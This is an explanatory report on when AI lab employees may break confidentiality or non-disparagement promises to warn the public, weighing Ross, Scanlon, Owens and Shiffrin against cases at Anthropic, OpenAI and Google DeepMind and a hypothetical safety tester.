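# When AI Lab Employees Should Keep Confidences and When They Should Warn the Public

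## The conflict an AI lab employee can face

People who work at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, promise to keep their employer's information confidential, and some also promise never to criticise the company. Employees may then learn through their work of a serious danger, or see their employer mislead the public about one, and have good moral reasons both to keep quiet and to speak. Most of the relevant philosophy is older than the AI industry and deals with promises, loyalty, complicity and the duty to warn.

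Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows a fairly mild form of the conflict. Frank Landymore reported in Futurism (2026) that Sharma had worked there since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since it began in early 2025. Sharma posted his resignation letter on Twitter on his last day, 9 February 2026, and the full text is in his *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026).

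Much of the letter is thanks. Sharma listed work he was glad to have done, including research on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He also wrote that the world is in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that inside the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In a footnote to those words, he named two internal documents in which he had discussed this in more detail. The first is called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the second is *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He added that he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevent it.

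So Sharma could tell the public that he was leaving, that he had seen values give way under pressure, and that he had written about it. He could name the documents, but he could not tell anyone what was in them. Their titles reveal little about their contents. The second document may show that the head of safeguards research found accountability at Anthropic lacking, but it may just as well be a proposal that the company took up, since Sharma also wrote that he was especially proud of his recent efforts on internal transparency mechanisms.

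Journalists handled the letter's lack of detail in different ways. Landymore called it "painfully devoid of specifics". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that Sharma said the safety team faced the pressures and cited concerns about bioterrorism. Sharma's letter was less specific. He wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself, in the organisation and in society at large, and he mentioned bioterrorism mainly as something he had built defences against. The public can't check a hint this vague, and Anthropic can't answer it.

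Sharma's silence was partly his own choice, as well as a result of the contract. He had invitations to podcasts and news programmes, but chose instead to enter "a period of silence to rest, reflect, and integrate".

### The duties in play

Sharma himself pointed to the duty to keep a promise. He owes this duty to Anthropic whether or not the documents turn out to be important.

Employees may or may not feel that they owe their colleagues loyalty, regardless of what they have signed. Sharma, for example, thanked his colleagues for their trust and praised their kindness.

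If Anthropic had told the public something that the documents show to be false, anyone who knew this and kept working on the company's public case would be taking part in a deception. Sharma did not allege that this had happened. If the documents describe a danger that outsiders could still do something about, he would have a reason to warn them, even if everyone at the company had been honest. Whether either duty applies depends on what the documents contain, so few people besides Sharma and the colleagues who read them can judge his choice.

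The promise also protects individuals and the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists reasons for redacting parts of the risk reports it publishes, including trade secrets, the privacy of individuals, and information that someone could exploit to cause harm. An internal document about defences against bioterrorism could easily contain such harmful information, and a person who published it as a warning might add to the danger.

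### Judging by results, and judging by duties

Moral philosophers disagree about cases like this. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. In the simplest version, the right act is the one that does the most good, and a promise matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it, such as disappointing the person it was made to or losing trust later on. For a consequentialist, Sharma had to estimate whether things would go better if the documents were public.

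Non-consequentialists hold that morality requires some acts and forbids others for reasons besides their outcomes. The main form of this view is deontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes as a theory about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. A deontologist can say that Sharma had a reason to keep the documents to himself simply because he had said he would.

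In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross built a test case for the disagreement. In it, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with everything else equal. The simple consequentialist has to say that the promise should be broken. Ross thought hardly anyone believes this on reflection, and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking the promise.

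Consequentialists can respond by assessing rules instead of single acts. A rule of keeping one's word probably does more good than a habit of recalculating every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such moves as attempts to mimic what is intuitively plausible in deontology. A consequentialist and a deontologist can therefore give an insider the same advice, whether to stay silent or to speak. (An insider here is a current or former lab employee who knows things through the job that the public does not.) Their reasons differ, and the difference becomes apparent when the expected benefit of speaking gradually rises and one of them changes the advice sooner than the other.

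### Ross's pro tanto duties

Deontologists also disagree about whether duties have exceptions. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) cites the notorious example in which you may not lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is. Ross read Kant as holding that the duty to keep promises is just as strict, so that breaking one is wrong however much distress it would relieve. An insider who accepted that view could not justify breaking a promise of confidentiality to warn the public.

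Ross thought this too rigid and consequentialism too simple. He proposed that people have several distinct duties, each of which always counts but can be outweighed by others. He called them *prima facie* duties, though he apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that might disappear on a closer look. He meant a real feature of the situation that remains after close examination. Many philosophers now prefer the term *pro tanto*, meaning "to that extent".

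Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you come across an accident with several victims. You know first aid, so you should stop and help, even though your friend will have to wait. Ross explains that you have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances the second is more of a duty. He wrote that we rightly feel compunction, though not shame, about breaking the promise, and that we ought to make it up to the other person somehow. If he is right, an insider who justifiably breaks a confidence still owes the employer something. One plausible way to meet that obligation is to reveal no more than the warning needs.

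Ross first listed seven duties and later folded two of them into others. The five that remain are fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (putting right one's own past wrongs), gratitude (returning services), beneficence (doing good generally) and non-maleficence (not injuring people). Keeping a confidentiality agreement falls under fidelity. Honesty towards the public also partly falls under fidelity, because Ross thought that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie in it. He also counted a lie as an injury to the person who hears it. An employee's duty to keep the company's secrets and their duty not to deceive outsiders on its behalf therefore both rest at least partly on promises. An employee who takes the first duty seriously because they made a promise would need to explain why they dismiss the second.

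Loyalty looks partly like a duty of gratitude, and warning strangers looks at first like a duty of beneficence. This weakens the case for speaking, because Ross held that promises normally come before beneficence, except when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. An employment contract is a weightier promise than agreeing to meet for coffee, because people sign it deliberately and others rely on it when they share information. On Ross's ranking, the insider therefore starts with a presumption in favour of silence.

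The presumption could give way because the harm is large enough, and some lab staff say they fear harm far larger than any road accident. It could also give way because the insider, unlike a passer-by, may have helped to build the dangerous thing. In that case, the insider may be under the duty not to injure others, which Ross thought more stringent than the duty to help them, and perhaps under the duty of reparation as well.

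Ross offered no formula for how much harm is enough to outweigh a promise. He compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is on the whole, and he accepted that whichever way we decide, "we are taking a moral risk". According to the encyclopedia's entry on Ross, the political philosopher John Rawls objected to theories of this type that a list of principles with no account of how to weigh them is only half a conception. Ross already had a reply of sorts, which was that a consequentialist who values both knowledge and pleasure has no formula for trading those off either. This seems a fair point against his rivals, but it doesn't help the insider much. The coffee case is easy because it is plain that the victims are lying in the road and that first aid works. Someone inside a lab may be unsure how likely the danger is and whether telling people would reduce it.

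### Contracts and ways of speaking out

Two kinds of contract term can limit what an employee says, and people often confuse them. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, forbids revealing specified non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even where the criticism reveals no secret. A former employee bound only by an NDA can say that the company is reckless but can't publish the confidential memo that persuaded them of it. If they are also bound by a non-disparagement clause, they can't call the company reckless either.

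Anthropic's policy treats public criticism differently from the release of confidential documents. In the version in force since July 2026, the company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on current or former staff in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The promise does not cover releasing confidential documents. Similarly, outside experts who review the company's risk reports must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. This version took effect five months after Sharma left, so it isn't evidence of what he had signed, but his letter fits this distinction because it made criticism public without releasing confidential documents.

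Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation through her work and reports it to end a harmful policy. She can report it inside the organisation, to the proper authorities, or to the public through the media. Boot holds that going to the public raises the most ethical questions. Some of what worries AI lab staff may break no rule, so this report defines whistleblowing slightly more broadly, as a member of an organisation disclosing its wrongdoing, or a danger it creates, to someone who could act on it.

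Leaking is passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, for any purpose. An employee who tells a reporter a product's launch date is leaking but not whistleblowing. Whistleblowing doesn't require a leak, because an employee can use an internal reporting channel. Someone who sends a journalist documents that show a concealed danger is both leaking and whistleblowing.

Resigning in protest need not involve either. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 to warn the public about AI, and wrote that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Others dissent and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of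 AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, made similar points and stressed that he was speaking for himself. All three cases come close to public warning without secrets, meaning alarm or criticism that reveals no confidential fact. Coxon's fits less well because he also described fears that executives express in private and tone down for the press.

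Sharma resigned and made criticisms, but his public letter wasn't whistleblowing on either definition, because he disclosed no particular wrong or danger. The two documents might have been internal whistleblowing, but outsiders can't find that out either.

### Can duty require disclosure?

People usually cite duty-based ethics against someone who would break a moral rule to do good, such as a campaigner who wants to lie for a good cause or an official so sure of the benefits that he would disregard a promise. An insider who breaks an NDA to save lives seems to be doing the same thing. The question is whether duty-based ethics can ever require the insider to speak.

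The duty not to lie does not by itself require an insider to disclose anything, since they can refuse to put their name to a false statement, or leave, and still reveal nothing. An obligation to disclose, if there is one, has to come from the danger to other people or from the insider's own part in causing or concealing it.

An insider might also be permitted to disclose information without being blameworthy for staying silent. Boot asks whether whistleblowing is a pro tanto wrong that needs a justification. Whistleblowers often face demotion, dismissal and even prison, so Boot also asks whether whistleblowing is supererogatory, which means good to do but beyond what duty demands.

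If an employee can give an adequate warning without revealing secrets, most of the conflict goes away, because the employee can alert people and still keep the promise of confidentiality. Hubinger and Marks could speak at some length without revealing secrets because they wanted to convey an opinion about the whole field. Sharma's letter is a reason to doubt that this always works. As far as anyone can tell, he broke no confidence, but readers learned almost nothing they could act on.

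An insider may also be unsure which moral view is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about the facts. The essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* contrasts the question of how likely nuclear war is to cause human extinction with the question of whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally. More evidence about the world could answer the first but might not help with the second. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, notes that a number of philosophers want people to consider both kinds of uncertainty when they decide what to do. Ross's moral risk is narrower, since he was sure of his duties and unsure only how they balanced in a given case. An insider might give a probability, or credence, of 70 percent to a view on which she should keep her promise and 30 percent to one on which silence would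 be a grave wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether she should follow the view she finds more likely or also consider how bad it would be to be mistaken.

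## When a promise of silence binds

Before weighing a promise of silence against the danger, an insider has to ask whether the promise binds at all. It may not if the employer obtained it with a threat or has since released the insider from it. Legal tests for contracts don't settle this moral question. A promise can bind morally even if no court would enforce it, and a company with a legally valid contract may still have no moral claim to the insider's silence.

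### Why promises bind

Ross thought it self-evident that making a promise creates a duty to keep it, and he did not look for a deeper justification. An employee who promises silence owes that duty to the company. Harm to outsiders matters only because the employee has other duties, which may outweigh the duty to keep the promise but never cancel it.

The entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts other philosophers' theories of the duty by the source of the obligation. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, distinguishes philosophers who appeal to the rules of a social practice from those who think breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. On the practice view, as Liberman (2020) puts it, promise-breakers free-ride on something valuable that other people maintain. A defender of that view could still ask whether the practice of selling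 silence about dangers is valuable.

T. M. Scanlon holds that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person to whom it was made. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he states a principle of fidelity, Principle F, which applies to an insider roughly as follows. An employee must stay silent if she voluntarily and deliberately led a company to expect her silence, knew that the company wanted to be sure of it, and meant to give that assurance, and if each side knew all this about the other. She may speak only if the company consents or she has some special justification.

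Principle F requires the employee to do what she promised, so giving the company a month's notice that she intends to talk is not enough, and neither is paying for the damage. The promise binds her even if the company did not change its plans in reliance on it, because the company had an interest in being assured of her silence and she gave it that assurance.

The exception for special justification depends partly on what outsiders could object to. On Scanlon's general theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the people who live with the consequences of a company's secrets are among those who can reject a principle. They could hardly object to a rule that lets firms rely on their staff not to pass designs to competitors, but they could reasonably reject one that lets a firm buy silence about a serious danger to them, with no exceptions. Their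 objection limits what the promise can require, whereas on Ross's account it is a separate consideration to weigh against the promise.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's explanation is circular. The company has reason to expect silence only if it believes the employee is obligated to stay silent, but that obligation is supposed to come from the expectation. An employment contract partly avoids this problem, because the company can expect silence just because the employee fears a lawsuit. But fear of a lawsuit seems a poor basis for a moral duty, so Scanlon's account probably works best where an employer trusts people to keep their word.

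Joseph Raz and David Owens explain promises without relying on expectations. They treat promising as a normative power, an ability to change one's obligations by communicating the intention to change them. Owens argues that people who accept promises often want authority over what someone else does, not merely correct information about it. If someone promises you a lift home, they give you the authority to decide whether they drive you. This account fits confidentiality agreements fairly well. A company that makes its staff sign one wants to decide what they disclose, and reliably predicting which employees will talk would not give it that control.

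Raz adds that a promise gives the promisor both a reason to keep it and a reason to disregard some of the reasons against keeping it. An employee who has promised confidentiality shouldn't reopen the question every time a disclosure would be interesting or do a little good. How far this goes depends on which reasons the promise excludes. It plausibly excludes the public's curiosity about an unreleased product, but it is much harder to believe that signing a hiring form excludes risks to people's lives.

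The lab's authority over the employee's conduct also doesn't extend to the strangers her conduct affects, since they signed nothing. That alone doesn't void her promise when keeping it could harm them, and Owens thinks it can still bind her.

### Promises to do wrong

In "Wicked Promises" (1985), J. E. J. Altham asked whether a promise to do something seriously wrong creates any obligation. Most people's first answer is no. A promise to help with a burglary doesn't seem to give the burglar even a weak claim to that help.

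Seana Shiffrin's account of promising suggests a reason for that answer. In "Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism" (2008), she describes a promise as the transfer of a right to decide. Before I promise you a lift, I may choose whether to give you one, and afterwards the choice is yours. But nobody has the right to choose burglary, so a promise to commit one transfers nothing. If an employee has a duty to warn people of a danger, the same reasoning implies that she had no right to stay silent about it and so could not sell that right. Shiffrin returned to the problem of promises to do wrong in "Immoral, Conflicting, and Redundant Promises" (2011).

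A further worry about letting such promises bind is that, if a promise always adds weight to the case for the promised act, people could make wrong acts permissible by promising to do them. If silence about a fault were just barely wrong, for example, an employer could make it permissible by getting enough employees to sign a promise to stay silent.

Owens disagrees, arguing in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (2016) that a binding promise can conflict with other obligations, so people can be obliged to keep even wicked promises. He concludes that neither theories that ground promising in natural rights nor theories that ground it in social practice can explain why a prior obligation should prevent a promise from binding. But a person can have an obligation that she ought not to fulfil. For Owens, an employee who promised to hide a danger may wrong someone whatever she does.

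Non-disclosure agreements about sexual harassment are a good test of these views because they are real promises of silence that harm outsiders. Victims are paid not to tell their stories or name their abuser. In *Selling Silence* (2022), Scott Altman, a law professor at the University of Southern California (not Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and appears below), supports laws that make such agreements unenforceable. He argues that the agreements protect abusers, endanger future victims and weaken deterrence.

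On Ross's account, a woman who signed such an agreement and later speaks out has a duty of fidelity to the man who harassed her, but the danger to the next victim outweighs it. The account is right that she should speak out, but it also implies that she should feel compunction and somehow make it up to her harasser, and few people would say she owes him that. Owens's account has the same difficulty if the agreement binds. Scanlon and Shiffrin can say more simply that the harasser never had a claim to her silence about what he might do to others, which seems to be a point in their favour.

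It is less clear how much of the argument applies to AI labs. A harassment agreement exists to hide a wrong that the promisee committed. A lab's confidentiality agreement covers thousands of harmless facts and perhaps an occasional dangerous one. Altman's reasoning therefore supports an exception for dangerous facts, but does little to show that the whole agreement is void. His conclusion is also about the law. A state might refuse to enforce a promise because such promises weaken deterrence, and courts do sometimes refuse to enforce secrecy that hides wrongdoing, but these refusals don't show that the promisor morally owes nothing.

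The same comparison arose in Britain in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a plan by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, whatever they have signed. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, wanted the change to be retrospective and argued that AI insiders need protection too. "The people who know are on the inside," she said. That is a good reason to worry about silence at AI labs. But a harassment victim knows that someone wronged her, while an AI insider may have only a forecast that many colleagues dispute, so a freedom to speak about anything alarming would permit far more disclosure than the harassment rule does.

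### A void promise and an outweighed promise

An insider may speak if her promise of silence never bound her, or if it did but gives way to something stronger. The difference affects how she may speak and what she owes afterwards.

If the promise never bound her, she owes the company nothing under it, so she can speak without asking permission or apologising. She may still have other reasons to be careful. For example, publishing a method for making a pathogen would be wrong whether or not she had signed anything.

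If an employee's promise of silence was binding but the danger outweighed it, she has overridden a real claim of the company's. So if there's time, she should ask the company for permission to speak before she discloses anything. The rest of the promise stays in force. Someone who promised a friend to quit smoking and lapses one evening still owes it to the friend not to smoke the next day. Likewise, an employee who rightly reveals one failed safety test must still keep the customer list confidential, along with any other tests that nobody needs to know about. If the company paid her specifically for her silence, she may owe some of the money back.

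Defects can also affect only part of a contract. Fraud in obtaining a signature may undermine the whole agreement, while wrongly applying an otherwise reasonable clause undermines only that application. Insiders who discover one outrageous clause sometimes talk as if the whole contract no longer binds them, but one bad clause doesn't necessarily release them from the rest.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo

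The best-known case of a pressured promise in the industry came to light in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many of them, that stake was worth millions of dollars.

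Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, had left the previous month. He wrote that he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later put it at roughly $1.7 million. He made clear that he had only declined new confidentiality obligations and was still bound by those he had accepted when he joined.

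Refusing to sign was very expensive for Kokotajlo, but it left him in a simpler moral position than colleagues who signed. He could criticise OpenAI without breaking his word, so nobody had to decide whether a promise made under pressure binds.

Scanlon's principle applies only to assurance that someone gives voluntarily, and it's doubtful that the employees who signed did so voluntarily. The difference between an offer and a threat matters here. An employee who is offered extra money for silence can refuse and keep everything she already had, but one who is told "sign, or lose what you have earned" loses something of her own if she refuses. The normative-power account supports the same conclusion. If the power to bind oneself is valuable because it gives people control over their obligations, then letting another party force its use with a threat defeats its purpose.

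Whether a threat stops a promise from binding depends mainly on whether the person making the threat was entitled to carry it out, and much less on how many people manage to resist. So it matters less that OpenAI's departing employees were well-paid professionals who could hire lawyers, or that Kokotajlo showed refusal was possible. A better defence of OpenAI is that its governing documents did give it power over the equity, so it was only telling people what it was entitled to do.

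The company soon abandoned that position. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it. A few days later Piper published documents that made this claim harder to believe, including company papers with Altman's signature that set out the power to cancel equity. She also reported that the company gave leavers seven days to sign and resisted when some asked for more time to get legal advice. A rushed deadline is a separate defect from the threat, because people can't meaningfully hand over authority without a chance to find out how much they are giving up.

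On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the obligation was mutual.

This letter ended the signers' promise on any account of promising, because it gave the consent that Scanlon's principle requires and returned the authority that Raz and Owens describe. If the threat had already invalidated the promise, the signers had been free to criticise OpenAI all along, and the letter only removed the risk of punishment. They also would not have had to return any money, because the equity was theirs before they signed.

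Anthropic's terms were milder. The company was publicly accused of paying at least one employee to promise never to disparage it and to keep that promise secret. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July 2024 that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that the company had been removing the terms since June, that past signers could say they had signed, and that it would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

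Severance pay beyond what a person has already earned is an offer, so these promises are more plausibly voluntary than OpenAI's were. But some of them are secret, which is a separate problem. If the public doesn't know that a former employee has agreed not to criticise a company, it can't discount that person's praise and will take it as an honest verdict. Outsiders therefore have a strong reason to reject a principle that makes secret clauses binding, even where the employee was happy to take the money.

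### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, began with Sofia Liguori, a researcher who publicly broke a clause. She joined in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. In August 2025, after maternity leave, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about the contract. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss it in a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and said those containing the word "genocide" were deleted.

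In April 2026, according to Breese, Google agreed to a classified contract with the Pentagon for "any lawful government purpose", after more than 600 employees had petitioned against working with it. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped work the day after the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

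A woman whose contract forbade her to criticise Google for life gave interviews anyway. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes at length from a BBC report in which she explained that she believed it was important for people to know what she was describing, and that "talking about facts is not criticizing".

These are two different defences. The remark about facts implies that she kept her promise, because the clause never covered what she said, while the importance of informing people is a reason for breaking the promise. The first defence is weak. People ordinarily criticise companies by selecting true and damaging facts, and Liguori went well beyond facts when she told the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there. Elsewhere she relied mostly on the second defence. She told Ette Media that even one person "breaking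 the rules from the inside makes the difference" (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026).

Much of what she criticised was already in the news, so her public warning revealed little that was secret. This reduces both the harm to Google and the benefit to the public, who could have learned about the contracts without her, though not what a member of staff thought of them. On Ross's account, she needed only a modest reason to speak to outweigh a modest claim to her silence, and a sincere concern about the use of AI in killing people seems stronger than that.

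She might also have argued that Google misled her. A promise obtained by deception fails on Scanlon's account because the assurance rests on a lie, and on the normative-power account because the promisor did not understand what she was giving away. Liguori said she had lost faith that the company would be true to its stated values. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that in 2025 Google dropped from its AI principles the commitments that ruled out weapons and surveillance. Those commitments were in force when she joined.

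But a company that sincerely holds a policy and later changes it has not deceived the people it hired before the change. Liguori would need evidence that Google already meant to abandon the commitments in 2023, or that her promise depended on them. On the second point, someone who agrees never to criticise a laboratory that rules out weapons work might reasonably say that this was the laboratory she had in mind. But firms change in many ways over a lifetime, and a promise that lapsed with every change of policy would give them almost no assurance.

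Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, also resigned in October and criticised Google's oversight of military uses. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that his and Liguori's departures led British colleagues to check their contracts, where they found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

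It matters morally that some of them had to look. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. This pressure differs from OpenAI's, since Google was offering them something they did not yet have. But a person who never noticed a clause can't have meant to assure anyone that she would comply with it, as Principle F requires, and she can't have communicated an intention to hand over that particular authority. The usual reply, that an adult who signs a contract accepts whatever is in it, is fair for terms that anyone would expect, such as keeping source code private. A lifelong ban on criticism is not an obvious thing to expect in a research job, and an employer who wants such a promise ought to point it out.

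### Whether non-enforcement releases anyone

The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. By then Google had made two concessions. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had recently revised its hiring contracts, and an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left.

Accounts of the new contracts differ slightly. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes Google as removing the agreement from them. Radar Digital reports more specifically that Google removed the part that extended the ban past the end of employment. If so, new hires can criticise the company after they leave but may still be barred from doing so while they work there. Existing contracts are unchanged. Staff want the clause removed from those too, and one told the Post that if it isn't enforceable, "the reason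 is to basically intimidate people".

Someone can say they won't sue you over a promise without releasing you from it. If a friend who lent you £500 says, "I'd never take you to court over it," you still owe the money. If the friend says, "Forget about it," you don't. Google's reported statement is closer to the first remark, because it describes what the company will do to employees who leave without clearly giving them permission to speak.

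The exact wording matters here, and reports of it differ. Breese writes that Google will not enforce the clause, the A.V. Club that it doesn't plan to, and Radar Digital that it does not apply the restriction to former employees. If the executive said that the restriction doesn't apply to them, most people would take that as permission. If the executive spoke only of enforcement, Google still claims that the clause binds them, though it has given up one way of pressing that claim.

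This difference is decisive on the authority view, because only the promisee can give back the authority, and it has to communicate that it is doing so. Scanlon's account leaves employees more room to speak. Once Google has told its staff that nothing will happen to those who leave and criticise it, it can hardly claim to be counting on their silence, and its interest in being assured is very weak. Strictly, though, Principle F requires Google's consent, and indifference does not quite amount to that. Ross would presumably say that the duty of fidelity survives until Google waives it, but carries little weight once Google has publicly stopped caring about the promise.

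Former employees can probably treat themselves as morally free to make honest criticisms, partly because of the statement and partly because the clause was weak to begin with. Neither reason would be quite enough alone. Relying on the statement to disclose anything confidential would be less safe, since it concerned disparagement. The statement also did not help current staff, who may have the most recent knowledge. It came too late to release Liguori in advance, because she had already given her interviews, at a time when she thought there was a real risk that Google would sue her.

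Google's refusal to change the old contracts also deserves criticism. Roth points out in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that someone who can release another person from a promise has some responsibility to do so when it is appropriate. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause against people who leave, it loses nothing by writing to release them, as OpenAI did in 2024. Keeping the clause still deters people, especially cautious ones, and staff who ask whether the company might change its mind have only an executive's word that it won't. Google replies that it has internal channels for raising concerns and has always encouraged open discussion of safety. That may be true, but it is a reason to think the clause is unnecessary.

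Anthropic's 2024 statement, which promised not to enforce old terms against people who raised safety concerns, had the same gap. But McCandlish also wrote that the company welcomed such feedback, and it is hard to invite people to speak while holding that they wrong you by speaking. His statement therefore comes closer than Google's to releasing people from their promise, though only for safety concerns.

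### One employee and three clauses

Suppose Ruth tests models for safety at an AI lab. When she joined, she signed a contract with three clauses that forbid her to reveal trade secrets, to reveal the results of internal safety tests, and to disparage the company, now or later. She read the contract carefully, nobody threatened her, and the company didn't lie to her.

In her second year she finds that a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping people make dangerous pathogens fails in 30 out of 100 attempts. Her managers know this and plan to release the model next month. They haven't told the public about the failures, though they haven't said anything false about them.

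The trade-secret clause covers how the lab trained the model, and the accounts agree that Ruth's promise binds her here. The company had good reason to want her assurance, and she was entitled to let it decide whether to publish the method. Outsiders have no grounds for complaint, because knowing the method would not protect them. Revealing some of the technical details could also help an attacker get past the safeguard, so her duty not to injure people is another reason for silence. She would have a reason to disclose part of the secret only if nobody could understand the danger without that part.

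The clause on safety results is harder. It has a respectable purpose, since early results are often wrong and testers may write more frankly when they don't expect their notes to be published. For most of what Ruth finds, the promise binds under every account. For the failing safeguard, Ross would have her weigh her duty of fidelity against the danger to the public, and against her own part in it if she helped to build the model. A 30 percent failure rate doesn't settle that comparison, because she also needs to know how much the model would help someone who got past the safeguard and whether outsiders could act on the information before the release.

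Scanlon would have Ruth ask whether people at risk could reasonably reject a principle that required her silence. They probably could if the danger is serious and the company has refused to delay. If the result is marginal, or the company is about to fix the fault, their objection is much weaker, and the company's interest in being able to trust its testers should prevail. On Shiffrin's view, the answer depends largely on whether Ruth has a duty to warn. If she does, she could never have bound herself to silence on this point. If warning would be good but not required, she was free to promise not to do it, and the promise holds unless something outweighs it.

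Owens's account gives Ruth the most reason to feel uneasy, because the company has authority over whether she reveals the result and keeps that authority even though its managers decided badly. She should ask them to release her from her promise. Given what Roth writes about the responsibility of promisees, they may be wrong to refuse, but she would still be bound if they did. If she then speaks because the danger is great enough, she does the right thing but still wrongs the company. She should therefore give the failure rate and the release date, leave out the prompts that defeated the safeguard, and keep the rest of her promise.

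Nothing was wrong with the way Ruth signed the non-disparagement clause, so she can't use the arguments available to employees who left OpenAI. On Ross's account her promise counts, but if she breaks it, the company loses only its protection from fair criticism. Outsiders have good reason to reject a rule that lets the people who know most about a danger speak of it only favourably, so Scanlon's principle gives the clause little force on this subject. The clause would still bar her from mocking her manager's presentations. Even Owens, who would say that it binds her on every subject, can agree that it is the easiest of her three promises to outweigh, because she can break it without revealing a secret or helping an attacker.

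Unfortunately for Ruth, breaking this promise may also achieve the least. Outsiders couldn't check a charge of recklessness without evidence, just as they couldn't check Sharma's letter. The number that would make them listen is covered by the clause on safety results, and she has a much stronger reason to keep that promise.

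## What employees owe in loyalty

An employee can keep every promise she made to a company without being loyal to it. Someone who takes a firm's secrets on her first day breaks a promise and is dishonest, but she has hardly had time to form a loyalty that she could betray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines loyalty roughly as a disposition to keep up an attachment that one values for its own sake, even at some sacrifice, and at least not to endanger the interests of whoever one is attached to. Such an attachment can be badly placed, and Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, holds that disloyalty is always a vice but that loyalty is not always a virtue.

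If employees do owe loyalty, it requires more of them than their contracts do. After OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms in 2024, most of them could criticise the company without breaking their word. Loyalty might still have required them to complain privately first, or not to time the complaint to do the most damage. It might also have required them not to repeat what a colleague admitted over lunch.

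Ross's duty of gratitude doesn't fully explain loyalty. The encyclopedia points out that the man the Good Samaritan rescued may have owed him gratitude, but did not owe him loyalty. An engineer may likewise be grateful to a lab for training her and think that several years of good work have repaid the lab.

### Whether a company can be an object of loyalty

The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in the 1980s that a company is the wrong kind of thing to be loyal to, so employees owe it no loyalty, not even a duty that other considerations could outweigh. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, finds two premises in the argument: loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and the relationship between employee and company doesn't demand that.

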